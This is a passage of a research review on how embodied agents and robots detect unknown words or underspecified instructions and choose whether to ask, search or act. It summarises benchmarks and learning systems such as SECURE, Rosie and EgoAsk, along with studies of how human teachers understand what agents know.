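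The researchers also measured the certainty of a model that had learned to predict actions without any information about requests. They defined certainty as the difference between the probabilities of acting and not acting on a piece, so a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a certainty of 0. Average certainty was 0.84 for pieces that drawers asked about and 0.95 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much for certainty to predict well when a person would ask.

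The models may have been better at recognising unclear instructions than these low scores suggest. One drawer may ask where a tree goes, while another guesses and corrects it later. If the model predicts a question and the drawer guessed, the score counts a false alarm, even if a question would have been sensible. Madureira and Schlangen had no data on how well people would do at the same prediction task, so nobody knows how close to 1 a model could get. They suggest training models on whether their questions improve the outcome of the game instead of on whether people asked.

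The requests were also mostly about missing details. *Are you telling me to put glasses on the dog?* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) classified each one by its content and found that drawers usually asked about position, size, direction, relations between objects, or a person's pose and expression. The drawers already had these concepts, so a model that predicted these requests perfectly would be good at noticing underspecified instructions but might still be poor at noticing unknown words.

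### Robots that act when they should hold back

Other researchers have tested whether a robot's model will refuse or ask for clarification when the robot can't carry out an instruction as given. They call both responses abstention.

In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) created 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets. Six models had to respond as a robot with a camera and a gripper, and every instruction was one they shouldn't carry out. Some instructions mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, for example, and others asked for "the wooden block" when there were several. The table shows how often each model abstained.

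| Model | All instructions | Object absent | Several objects fit | Robot lacks a sense or ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% | 9.5% |

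The models did worst when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 didn't abstain on any of these 420 instructions. Its most common failure, according to Yeke and colleagues, was picking one plausible object. It also sometimes described an object that wasn't there. Reasoning at length lowered the abstention rate of a smaller version, GPT-5.4 Mini, from 14.2% without reasoning to 9.8% at the highest setting.

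The prompt explains part of these results. The standard version called for an action-oriented response and didn't mention that the robot could refuse or ask. When the researchers added a list of reasons to abstain, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics ER's from 18.2% to 90.8%. But the list closely matched the categories in the test. The test also contained no instructions that the robot should have carried out, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

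Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, did measure false alarms. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, tests agents that answer questions about a building from video or by exploring it. It contains 1,636 questions that an agent can't answer from what it sees and 1,636 that it can. For example, an agent can't tell what is on "the white cabinet" when there are several, or what is inside a closed box. Unanswerable questions seem to be common. In an initial survey, 50 people wrote 500 questions for a robot, and the researchers judged that it should abstain on 32.4% of them.

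People recognised 91% of the unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 43%, while GPT-5 recognised 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1%. In a related test, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected unanswerable questions with a recall of 44% and a precision of 92%. It therefore missed 56% of them but wrongly abstained on only about 4% of the answerable questions, given that the benchmark has equal numbers of each kind.

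Wu and colleagues found that prompting an agent that explored buildings reduced the misses but greatly increased the false alarms. They used 184 questions of each kind, so readers can work out approximate counts from the reported percentages.

| Prompt | Unanswerable questions it recognised | Answerable questions it wrongly abstained on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 of 184 | 38 of 184 |
| General advice on abstaining | 150 of 184 | 119 of 184 |
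| Detailed advice on abstaining | 183 of 184 | 184 of 184 |

With the detailed prompt, the agent abstained on every question except one, which was unanswerable. Its recall of 99.5% would therefore be misleading on its own, because the agent also abstained on every answerable question. The models that Yeke and colleagues prompted may not have done the same, but their test couldn't have detected it if they had.

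Training on examples looked more promising. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 83% recall and 89% precision. However, it did almost as well when trained with random images, and a simple classifier that used only the words in the question reached 85% recall and 86% precision. The model had apparently learned which questions sounded unanswerable. This wouldn't help with a question like "What is on the white cabinet?", where the answer depends on how many white cabinets there are.

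In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) made it harder for an agent to succeed by relying on wording alone. They took instructions to find an object in a particular room and used a language model to replace each object with a plausible one that wasn't in the room. The original and altered instructions share a building, starting point and room, but only the original can be carried out. The agent has to go to the room, search it, and either identify the object or report that it isn't there.

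Their agent, ROAM, uses a trained navigation system to reach the room and a language model to search it. They compared it with agents that use one approach throughout. The last column below is the second column of results divided by the first.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and made the right decision | Right decisions among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |
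| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| DUET, a trained navigation system | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with marked images | 39.4% | 22.0% | 56% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 14.0% | 47% |
| NavGPT | 8.2% | 5.4% | 66% |

Half of the instructions were possible, so an agent that always gave the same answer would be correct about 50% of the time, provided it reached the room equally often for possible and impossible instructions. None of the agents did much better than this. ROAM's advantage came mainly from finding the right room more often.

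An agent could also be right by luck if it reported an object missing without searching. Su and colleagues therefore created a stricter score, which for each attempt is equivalent to:

*R* × *D* × *C* × min(*p*/*ℓ*, *ℓ*/*p*)

*R* is 1 if the agent reached the room, and *D* is 1 if it made the right decision; each is otherwise 0. *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view. The last term penalises searches whose length, *p*, is too short or too long compared with a reference length, *ℓ*. ROAM's best average was only 6.1%, against 4.2% for DUET. With GPT-4o, ROAM made more correct decisions than with GPT-3.5 but scored slightly lower, because it searched for much longer.

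The models in these three studies are all older than GPT-6-astra, which Wu and Xiao tested on redefined words, so newer models may do better. But high recall alone doesn't make any model a good detector.

### Absent objects and unknown words

None of the three benchmarks directly tests whether an agent notices an unknown word. They mostly involve absent objects, false premises and vague references, described in ordinary language. Yeke and colleagues even told the model that labelled their photographs to use common nouns that a non-expert would recognise.

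Their closest test to a missing concept is the category of instructions that require a sense or an ability the robot lacks. For example, the robot might be told to check whether an orange smells bad when it has no sense of smell. The word "smell" is in the language model's vocabulary, but nothing in the robot can ground it, just as nothing in Rosie could ground "warm". GPT-5.4 abstained on only 8.5% of these instructions. In some cases, it proposed squeezing an object to find out whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. This suggests that a language model's large vocabulary can hide gaps in the robot's concepts, because the model can write a fluent plan using words that the robot can't ground.

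A robot may also mistake an unknown concept for an absent object. ROAM identifies objects with Grounding DINO, the detector that failed to recognise a "granny smith" in Rubavicius and colleagues' tests. If someone sent ROAM to find a granny smith, it might look at one, fail to recognise it, and report that there was none in the room. VLN-NF would count this report as a false alarm because the object is there, although the robot does have a gap in its knowledge.

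Some systems don't have a separate category for unknown words. *CATWAY* (2026) has a language model classify instructions to a robot as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. An instruction is infeasible if the robot lacks an object, location or capability that it needs. An unknown verb could fall under "infeasible", because the robot can't perform the action, or under "ambiguous", because it doesn't know which action the speaker means. Neither label shows that the robot could solve the problem by learning a definition.

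It is therefore hard to predict from these scores how often an agent would miss an unknown word. An invented word might be easier to notice than an absent object, while a common word with a new meaning might be harder. Researchers could measure this directly by adapting the paired design of VLN-NF. They could give an agent the same instruction before and after teaching it the new term. Failing to ask a question before the teaching would count as a miss, and asking one afterwards would count as a false alarm.

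## Deciding whether to ask, search or act

An agent that has noticed a gap in its knowledge may still do better not to ask about it, because answering takes the teacher's time and some mistakes are easy to undo. *Processing embodied conversation for interactive task learning* (Rubavičius, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between the teacher's effort in answering and the risk of acting on beliefs that may be wrong.

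The comparison needs four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts correctly on its present beliefs, *q* the probability that it does so after an answer, *L* the cost of a mistake, and *c* the cost of answering. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking first has an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when:

*c* < (*q* − *p*)*L*

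The numbers in this table are illustrative. They show the teacher's time used, in seconds, if an answer takes 20 seconds and removes all doubt (*q* = 1).

| Task | *p* | *L* | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a mug, fairly sure which one | 0.9 | 60 | 6 | 20 |
| Fetch a mug, unsure which one | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Throw out old papers, fairly sure which ones | 0.9 | 1,800 | 180 | 20 |

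The agent should fetch the mug without asking if it is fairly sure, but it should ask before throwing out papers even if it is just as sure. For the mug, asking first and fetching without asking are equally good when *p* is two thirds.

This calculation covers a single task, but an answer can be useful for years. If the doubt about the mug came up ten times and the agent never learned from its mistakes, acting would take 60 seconds in total and asking once would take 20. An agent that learns from being corrected has less need to ask. *Comparing dialogue strategies for learning grounded language* describes a learner that could handle corrections and its own uncertainty, and reports that it learned word meanings as accurately as a fully supervised learner, with less effort from the tutor.

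The agent also needs a reasonable estimate of *p*, and it can't calculate one for a concept until it has added that concept to its hypotheses.

### Adding "granny smith" to the hypotheses

SECURE (Rubavicius et al., 2025) is a system for robots that have to rearrange objects when they don't know a concept in the instruction. The main example is "put the two granny smith apples inside the basket".

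A language model translates "the two granny smith apples" into a logical formula. If the formula contains a predicate that isn't in the agent's vocabulary, the agent adds it and gives every object in view a probability of satisfying it. In the apple experiment, these starting probabilities were slightly more informative than 0.5, which would represent complete ignorance. The robot took them from Grounding DINO, which located all the apples when given the phrase "granny smith apple" and scored how well each one matched.

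The agent then has to learn what granny smiths look like. A vision model represents each object as a list of numbers. The agent averages the lists for objects it believes are granny smiths, giving more weight to those it is surer of, and does the same for objects it believes are not. It judges a new apple by comparing its list with these two averages. The averages stay in memory, so the agent can use them in the next scene, where the apples are different.

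### What "the two" rules out

The word "the" also carries information. If there are five apples on the table and we ignore the starting scores, all 32 possibilities are equally likely. "The two granny smith apples" means exactly two, so the instruction rules out 22 possibilities before anyone points at an apple, leaving only the ten ways of choosing two apples from five.

The same logic applies to the answers. If the agent says "show me a granny smith" and the user points to one, four possibilities remain, because any of the other apples could be the second. If it says "show me the two granny smiths", the user points to both, and the agent can infer that the other three are something else. With "the one granny smith", a single gesture would settle all five apples. If the user pointed to apple *a*, the agent would add this to its knowledge, where ¬ means "not":

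grannysmith(*a*) ∧ ¬grannysmith(*b*) ∧ ¬grannysmith(*c*) ∧ ¬grannysmith(*d*) ∧ ¬grannysmith(*e*)

The agent learns a lot from one gesture this way, but this depends on the user choosing words carefully. If someone said "the two granny smiths" without noticing a third behind the basket, the agent would store the third as a negative example of a granny smith.

### Choosing between a question and an attempt

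SECURE's questions all consist of "show me" and a phrase built from the words of the instruction. The agent can change "the two" to "a" or "all", but it can't combine words from different phrases. For example, after an instruction about red cylinders and a cube, it can't ask for a red cube, because there may not be one.

It scores each possible question, and the option of attempting the task, with this formula:

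value = *θ*₁ × expected information gain + *θ*₂ × expected reward

Information gain is how much the agent expects its uncertainty about the objects to fall. The weights *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ determine how much it favours learning over finishing the task, and the agent learns these weights by trial and error in simulation.

A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns −1, so if the agent's best guess about the scene has probability *P*, the expected reward for acting on it is 2*P* − 1. A question has a negative reward, which depends on how many objects the user has to point to and how many predicates the user has to interpret. For the apples, Rubavicius and colleagues set this reward at −0.2 per object and −0.6 per predicate. "Show me a granny smith" therefore has a reward of −0.8, and "show me the two granny smiths" has a reward of −1.0.

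With the five equally plausible apples, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Cost of question | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 1 in 10 | −0.8 |
| Ask for a granny smith, then act | 0.8 | 1 in 4 | −1.3 |
| Ask for the two granny smiths, then act | 1.0 | Certain | 0 |

The agent would do better to ask nothing than to ask the less demanding question, which takes almost as much effort as the other one and still leaves the agent guessing. SECURE doesn't calculate these totals, but its information gain serves a similar purpose, because a question that settles the whole scene removes more uncertainty.

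### Learning from a wrong pick

If SECURE decides to act and picks up the wrong apple when asked for a granny smith, the user might point to it and say, "No. This is a golden delicious." The agent learns that the apple is a golden delicious, which may be another new concept. It also infers that the apple isn't a granny smith, since picking it up would otherwise have been correct. It needs the "no" for this inference because it doesn't assume that one label excludes another, as an object can be both red and a cube.

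The agent's inferences depend on what it was doing. If it announces that it has finished and the user says, "No. This is a granny smith," it learns that the apple is one of the two and should be in the basket. Rubavicius and colleagues wrote these inferences by hand for three actions (picking, placing and declaring the task complete), so a robot that could also drive between rooms would need more.

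### The blocks and apple experiments

Rubavicius and colleagues compared SECURE with two simpler agents. The first, a literal agent, could ask questions and learn from corrections, but it didn't work out the logical consequences of an answer, so it treated "show me a cube" and "show me the one cube" as equally informative. The second, a correction-only agent, couldn't ask questions.

The simulated world contained six or seven blocks. The agents began without the concepts for three textures, three shapes and seven colours, though they already had spatial relations such as "behind" and quantifiers such as "every". Each agent worked through the same 60 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. A program that always answered correctly took the place of the user. Questions carried a small penalty of 0.1 per object and 0.1 per predicate. Averaged over five runs, SECURE and the literal agent, which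 could both ask questions, earned significantly more reward than the correction-only agent. SECURE was ahead of the literal agent for most of the run, but the two were level around tasks 33 to 37. SECURE was also about 5% better than the literal agent and 10% better than the correction-only agent at identifying the objects an instruction referred to.

The researchers then gave the agents misleading starting beliefs about texture. When the agents started out assigning each texture a probability of 0.7 for every object, the literal agent became about as bad at identifying objects as the correction-only agent, while SECURE did about as well as before. Starting at 0.3 removed the differences between the agents. This makes sense because the agent mostly learns from the logic which objects a word doesn't apply to, and an agent that starts at 0.3 already thinks the word probably doesn't apply.

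In the apple experiment, a real robot arm worked through four scenes, each with exactly two granny smiths among other varieties. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders of the scenes. They scored the identification of granny smiths at the start of each task using F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Agent | Total reward over four scenes | Cost of questions and mistakes | Identifying granny smiths |
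|---|---|---|---|
| Correction-only | −3.70 | 7.70 | 50.5% |
| Literal | −3.45 | 7.45 | 45.1% |
| SECURE | 0.47 | 3.63 | 51.6% |

SECURE halved the total penalty, but it was hardly better than the correction-only agent at recognising granny smiths at the start of a task. Asking "Show me the two granny smiths" adds 1 to the penalty, as does a failed attempt, so its total equals between three and four questions or mistakes in four scenes. It probably still needed help in most of them. Its advantage seems to have come more from asking a question that settled the current scene than from learning the concept faster. The literal agent typically asked to see one granny smith and then picked up several wrong apples.

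The result also depends on the penalties the researchers chose. Assuming that nearly all of SECURE's total penalty came from questions and that its behaviour stayed the same, the correction-only agent would have done better if the penalty for a wrong pick were below about 0.47 instead of 1. A penalty that low may be realistic for apples, since saying "no, this is a russet" takes little effort and the robot can put the apple back.

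### When a correction reveals the gap

SECURE learns about "granny smith" because the term appears in the instruction. An agent can also fail at an instruction whose words it knows, and discover from the teacher's reaction that it lacked a concept. For example, the robot on the boat put the mug behind the kettle as instructed, and the mug slid off. If the sailor then says, "No, secure it," the agent has an unknown word to ask about, where the original instruction had none.

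Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) use the example of wiping a table in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*. Marker pen needs fast, firm strokes, but almonds need slow, gentle ones or they scatter. The agent can measure speed and force, but it has no concept of "gently" and doesn't know that almonds should be wiped that way. It wipes them hard, and the teacher says, "No, wipe almonds gently." From this correction, the agent can infer that the substance in front of it is almonds, that almonds require gentle wiping, and that its last action wasn't gentle.

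A teacher may also just say "No, gently" without giving a reason, so the agent has to work out what about the situation calls for gentleness. In the experiments, coloured shapes took the place of substances. If the agent sees a red square and hears "no, do it quickly", the rule could be about red things, squares, or only red squares, so the agent raises its confidence in all three rules. If it later acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", it lowers its confidence in the rule about red things.

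Appelgren and Lascarides gave each agent 100 situations in each of five trials and counted the average number of mistakes.

| Agent | Teacher gives the reason for every rule | Teacher gives the reason for half the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Learns only that it was right or wrong | 10 | 16 |
| Doesn't learn from "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Doesn't learn what a word excludes | 10 | 22 |
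| Learns from everything the teacher says | 5 | 11 |

The full agent made far fewer mistakes than one that learned only from being right or wrong, so the content of a correction is useful as well as the "no". The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the rules were harder to satisfy in the condition where half the reasons were missing. The random agent made twice as many mistakes in that condition, even though it ignores the teacher. In both conditions, the full agent made roughly a third as many mistakes as the random agent.

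But a correction only reveals the concepts it mentions. "No, gently" can introduce "gently", but if the teacher said it because the object is red, an agent with no concept of red can't form the right rule. Appelgren and Lascarides avoided this problem by making sure the teacher named every relevant colour in some other correction.

*Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023) considers a restaurant robot that doesn't know that brandy glasses and burgundy glasses are different. The teacher shows the robot a glass and asks what it is. If the robot gives the wrong name, the teacher says what the glass isn't and what it is. If the robot doesn't know the correct name, it adds a concept for it, with this glass as the first example.

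The first time the robot confuses brandy glasses with burgundy glasses, it can ask how they differ. The teacher might answer that brandy glasses have short stems. Because this answers a question about differences, it also implies that burgundy glasses don't, and that the two kinds are probably alike in other ways. If the robot already knows that one kind has a wide bowl, it can tentatively assume that the other does too.

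In one example from Park and colleagues, the robot gives a glass a probability of 0.61 of being a brandy glass and 0.62 of being a burgundy glass, and is 90% sure that the glass has a short stem. Once the robot knows that brandy glasses have short stems, the probability for brandy rises to 0.91, while the probability for burgundy stays at 0.62. They found that agents that used general statements like this one, and their implications, learned from fewer examples than agents that only received labels. They assumed that the teacher knew all the differences and described them correctly.

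### Asking about a word the robot hasn't heard

*Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an office robot that can go to a room, deliver an object to a person, or move an object between rooms. When the robot hears an unknown word, it tries to guess what kind of word it is before asking for any examples.

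When a word isn't in its vocabulary, the robot finds the three most similar words it knows. It measures similarity with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. If any of the three describes something perceptible, the robot says that it hasn't heard the new word and asks whether it refers to a property such as a colour, shape or weight. If the person says yes, the robot asks whether the new word means the same as one of the similar words. This is how it learned that "tall" meant the same as "long". If none of the similar words is a synonym, the robot creates a new concept.

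If the word isn't perceptual, the robot can use the meaning of a similar word without asking, such as interpreting "grab" as "deliver". This saves a question, but the closest known meaning may be wrong, which is also a risk when VAL matches "get an onion" to moving.

To learn a new perceptual concept, the robot asks about nearby objects, even though the one it has to fetch may be in another room. It asks up to three such questions per command, and is more likely to ask about concepts for which its classifier is less reliable. If the classifier is very unreliable, the robot asks the person to show it an object that the word describes, or one that the word doesn't describe. Otherwise, it points to the object it is least sure about and asks whether the word applies. Yedidsion's *Robots that Learn to Communicate through Natural Human Dialog* reports that a questioning policy learned by reinforcement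 learning identified objects more accurately and in shorter dialogues than a fixed policy.

In a demonstration, a person told the robot to move "a rattling container" from a lounge to Bob's office. The robot asked whether "rattling" was a property of an object (yes) and whether it meant the same as "empty" (no). It then asked for examples from a nearby table. The person picked up a full pill jar and a container half full of beans as things that rattled, and a water bottle as something that didn't. The robot drove to the lounge, chose the right container from several and took it to Bob.

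Three examples were enough because the robot had already lifted, dropped, pushed and otherwise handled 32 household items with its arm, recording the sounds and the forces on its joints. For each word, it trains a separate classifier for each combination of action and sense, and relies most on those that fit the examples best. The person therefore didn't have to explain that rattling is a sound, whereas Rosie's teacher has to say that "orange" is a colour. But the robot can apply "rattling" only to objects it has already handled.

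Thomason and colleagues also tested whether learning reduced the number of questions the robot asked to clarify commands. They hired people online to give commands to a simulated version of the robot, trained it on those conversations, and then tested it with new people. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar, earlier experiment. The table shows the average number of clarification questions in conversations that ended with the correct command.

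| Task | 2019, before training | 2019, after training | 2020, before training | 2020, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | 3.0 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Deliver an object | 6.8 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Move an object between rooms | 22.3 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

Only the 2020 improvement in deliveries, an 18% fall, is statistically significant. For moving objects, training only the robot's perception reduced the number of questions to 14.1, but also training its parser cancelled most of this gain. The 2019 results are particularly uncertain because few people reached the correct command. On average, only 9.5% did so when moving an object between rooms.

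The 2020 training used conversations with about 560 people. Their answers saved later users two or three questions per delivery, so the people who taught the robot weren't the ones who benefited. Some of the answers were also wrong. Seven people said a plain yellow mustard container wasn't yellow, while nine said it was. The robot therefore took a majority vote, which Rosie didn't need to do because it had a single trusted teacher. Of the 22 new concepts the robot learned, eight were useless for telling objects apart because their classifiers gave the same answer for every object.

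### Searching for the object

If the agent knows all the words but can't see the object, it may be able to find the object without help. In 2016, Mininger and Laird gave Rosie four sources of information about where something is, and had it try them in this order:

1. What it currently remembers about the object's location
2. Its long-term memory, such as where it last saw the object or where people usually keep it
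3. The teacher
4. A physical search, by turning around to scan the room or driving through the building

Rosie asks the teacher before driving around to search, since the teacher may be able to answer in a few seconds. But this order is fixed, so Rosie doesn't weigh interrupting the teacher against how long the search would take.

Rosie also puts off searching until it needs the object or person. If it has to deliver a package to Alice, it picks up the package first and then looks for Alice. When it asks for help, the teacher can teach it a search strategy instead of telling it the location. For example, "Think of an office of Alice" sends Rosie to Alice's office, and it can then use the same strategy to look for other people.

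Mininger and Laird tested these strategies in a simulated building with eight rooms, thirty objects and eight people. After each request, every object and person had a 20% chance of moving. Using only its current memory, Rosie failed to find 90% of the 20 targets. Using only physical search, it found all of them but had to visit many rooms. With both kinds of memory and physical search, it found everything with much less driving. Rosie did about as well with five strategies taught by the teacher, one lesson each, as with strategies written by the programmers, visiting 3.6 rooms per target compared with 3.75. Mininger and Laird left asking for help out of the test because the result would have depended on the teacher.

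Searching works less well when the agent lacks the concept it needs to recognise the object. Mininger and Laird note that Rosie can't handle situations where it sees an object but doesn't recognise it because the teacher used an unfamiliar name or visual attribute. An agent that isn't sure it would recognise the object should therefore ask what it looks like before searching the building.

### Consulting a language model first

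An agent can use a language model to suggest a word's meaning without taking any of the teacher's time. The office robot does a simple version of this with word embeddings. It suggested that "rattling" might mean "empty", which was wrong, and that "tall" might mean "long", which was right for its purposes. In both cases, the person only had to say yes or no.

This kind of confirmation can take less time on average than either trusting the model or asking an open question. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model's suggestion is right 80% of the time, a mistake wastes 60 seconds and an open question takes 20. Trusting the model loses an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds. If confirming the suggestion takes 5 seconds, and the agent asks the open question only when the suggestion is wrong, the average is 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 seconds. If a mistake wastes half an hour, trusting the model loses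 360 seconds on average and confirming still takes 9.

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the type of gap. It may well define "abaft" correctly, but it is much less useful when a particular group uses a word in its own way, as in Wu and Xiao's tests. A robot also can't work out from general knowledge which mug belongs to its user.

### Choosing which gap to ask about

A household robot lacks so much of this personal knowledge that it can't ask about all of it. Most of the missing knowledge is facts about particular objects, such as who owns a mug or where it belongs, and the robot may already have all the general concepts involved. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing what to ask. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot, and the robot asks questions while the user does everyday activities.

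When the user handles a cup, EgoAsk looks up household tasks the robot can do with cups, such as filling one with water or putting it away. For each task, a language model identifies personal information the robot might need. The model has to propose two possible answers and explain how each would affect what the robot does, which should discourage questions whose answers make no difference. EgoAsk removes information it already has and postpones questions the user recently skipped.

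The language model then gives each remaining gap two scores from 0 to 2. Relevance (*R*) measures the connection to what the user is doing, and utility (*U*) measures how much the answer would help the robot later. The value of asking is their product:

*V* = *R* × *U*

Suppose the user is drinking from a cup. A question about what they usually drink from it might score 2 for relevance and 2 for utility, which multiply to a value of 4. A question about where they keep the cup might score 0 for relevance and 2 for utility, giving a value of 0. EgoAsk asks the question with the highest value, or waits if they are all 0. Multiplying the scores rules out useful questions at the wrong moment, so EgoAsk would not ask about storage until the user puts the cup away.

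Unlike SECURE's formula, EgoAsk's has no term for the burden of asking. A question gets the same score whether the user is relaxing at the table or carrying a pot of boiling water, although EgoAsk has separate conditions for when it may speak.

Hu and colleagues asked 18 people to tidy objects in a simulated home under three conditions: teaching the robot on their own initiative, answering its questions after tidying, or answering them while tidying. Overall workload didn't differ significantly. People found it easier to keep track of what the robot still needed to know when it asked questions, and they had less need to recall the situation when it asked during the task. Eleven of the 18 ranked questions during the task first. Others found the questions interrupted them, and some said they would rather answer once they had finished, so how disruptive a question is depends on the person as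 well as the timing.

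## What human teachers understand of the agent's gaps

A good, well-timed question can still fail if the teacher doesn't know how to answer it. Lawley and MacLellan quote an older exchange in which a teacher introduces Tic-Tac-Toe to Rosie and names a legal action, "place". Rosie asks, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?" The teacher answers "move 1 to 2". Few people other than the researchers who built Rosie would know to say this.

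Before answering, the teacher has to guess which words the agent already knows and what form of answer it can use. Afterwards, the teacher has to judge whether the agent understood the answer as intended. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a teacher's beliefs about what an agent knows and can do.

An agent's question slightly improves the teacher's mental model of the agent by revealing one gap, but it doesn't reveal the others. In the EgoAsk study by Hu and colleagues, one participant's account raised the problem of who was responsible for anything the robot hadn't asked about. A teacher could easily take an agent's silence to mean that nothing is missing, which is risky because agents fail to notice so many gaps.

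### Ten students and the Tower of Hanoi

In 2018, Ramaraj and Laird had ten University of Michigan students teach Rosie to solve the Tower of Hanoi with verbal instructions and demonstrations. The study used Wizard-of-Oz testing, in which a person behind the scenes does some of the machine's work. According to Ramaraj's summary, *Enabling Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, the students got better at teaching over time, and some liked that Rosie responded to every instruction. But some found the response too vague when an instruction failed, and one wanted Rosie to say which part of the sentence it hadn't understood.

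The main problem was that Rosie gave too little information about how it perceived relations between objects. A student who sees one block on another can't tell whether Rosie has registered "on", "below", both or neither.

In *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, Ramaraj (2021) uses the example of building a tower from coloured blocks to list what a teacher needs to know about a robot: what it perceives (can it identify the blue block?), what it has stored (does it know what "larger" means?) and how it applies this knowledge to the scene (can it build the tower, and if not, why not?).

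### Working out why Rosie failed

In *Towards using transparency mechanisms to build better mental models* (2019), Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues measured how well people could diagnose Rosie's failures. They recruited 64 people online and showed them 12 exchanges in which Rosie failed to understand a teacher. In one, the teacher says that three locations in a line are captured, and Rosie replies that it doesn't see that. Participants chose a cause from a list, explained it in their own words, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

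Some failures involved only terms that Rosie and most people use in the same way, such as colours. Others involved terms that a robot may represent differently from people, such as "size" or "diagonal", or learned terms with hidden conditions, such as "captured". A person cannot tell from that word alone that the block on the location has to be red.

Participants who had no way to inspect Rosie identified the cause of 77.7% of the failures with common terms but only 28.9% of the rest. Their median confidence on the harder failures was still 4 out of 5, so many answers must have been both confident and wrong. A teacher who misjudges the cause may repair the wrong thing. For example, if three blue blocks are in a line, the teacher might define "in a line" again when the problem is with "captured".

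The researchers then gave participants two aids. One let them ask Rosie questions such as "What do you see?" or "What is 'matched'?" The other was a screen that showed the properties and relations Rosie perceived and that could highlight every object that fitted a learned term.

| Aid | Correct diagnoses of the harder failures |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Screen | 43.7% |
| Questions | 53.3% |
| Both | 55.5% |

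The improvement with the screen alone wasn't statistically significant. Questions helped more, and adding the screen made little further difference. Even with both aids, participants got almost half of these failures wrong.

A teacher can also catch an error before it causes a failure by asking Rosie for a definition. In one example, a teacher defines a location as "matched" if it is the same colour as the block on it. When asked, Rosie gives a definition that applies to any object with a block of its colour on it, not just to locations. A teacher who reads this carefully could notice that a red block with another red block on it would also count as matched.

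The participants diagnosed an agent that someone else had taught. A teacher who had just defined "captured" would remember the red block, so the 28.9% probably understates how well Rosie's own teacher would do. The figure is more relevant to a household where several people teach the same robot, or to a word that Rosie learned many games ago.

The wording of Rosie's reply may matter too. Ramaraj describes a teacher who correctly tells a robot that a blue block is on a green block, when the robot has only learned to call them "small" and "medium". If the robot replies "I don't see that", the teacher can't tell whether the problem is its camera or its vocabulary. "I don't know what a blue block is" would point to the missing concept. Ramaraj planned an experiment to compare such replies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a similar comparison for physical demonstrations. In one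 condition, the robot shows how it thinks it should move, and the teacher has to work out what it has misunderstood. In another, the robot states what it doesn't understand.

### What teachers try to do in a lesson

Ramaraj, Klenk and Mohan proposed a classification of teachers' intentions in 2020. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers’ Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, extended this work by watching ten people teach a robot to build walls from coloured blocks in a simulated world. Ramaraj played the robot, as the participants knew, and followed a script based on what such agents can learn. The teachers had five kinds of intention:

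- to inform the robot of something new ("All these objects are cylinders")
- to expand what it knows, as when one teacher scattered the blocks of a blue wall and said, "This is not a blue wall"
- to evaluate what it has learned ("Is this a wall?")
- to correct its knowledge, for example by demonstrating "left of" after the robot said it didn't know the phrase
- to revise an instruction, for example by replacing a confusing definition of a vertical line with a demonstration

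Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan criticise earlier dialogue models, including Rosie's from 2012, for being driven largely by what the robot needs to learn. Rosie lets the teacher interrupt, but most of its dialogue starts when it notices a gap in its knowledge. This suits a teacher who wants to inform or correct the agent, because its questions invite such answers. A teacher who wants to evaluate the agent needs to find out what it knows.

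Evaluation can also catch gaps that the agent misses. Rosie misread "clear" in Kirk's experiment, and a teacher who asked it to point out the clear locations would have seen it point to occupied ones too.

In the wall study, an uninformative reply blocked this kind of checking. One teacher asked the robot to build a wall, and it replied that it couldn't. The teacher asked, "Why can't you do that?" The robot's script had no answer, so the robot repeated its reply. When another teacher used "left of" and the robot said it didn't know the phrase, the teacher immediately gave an example.

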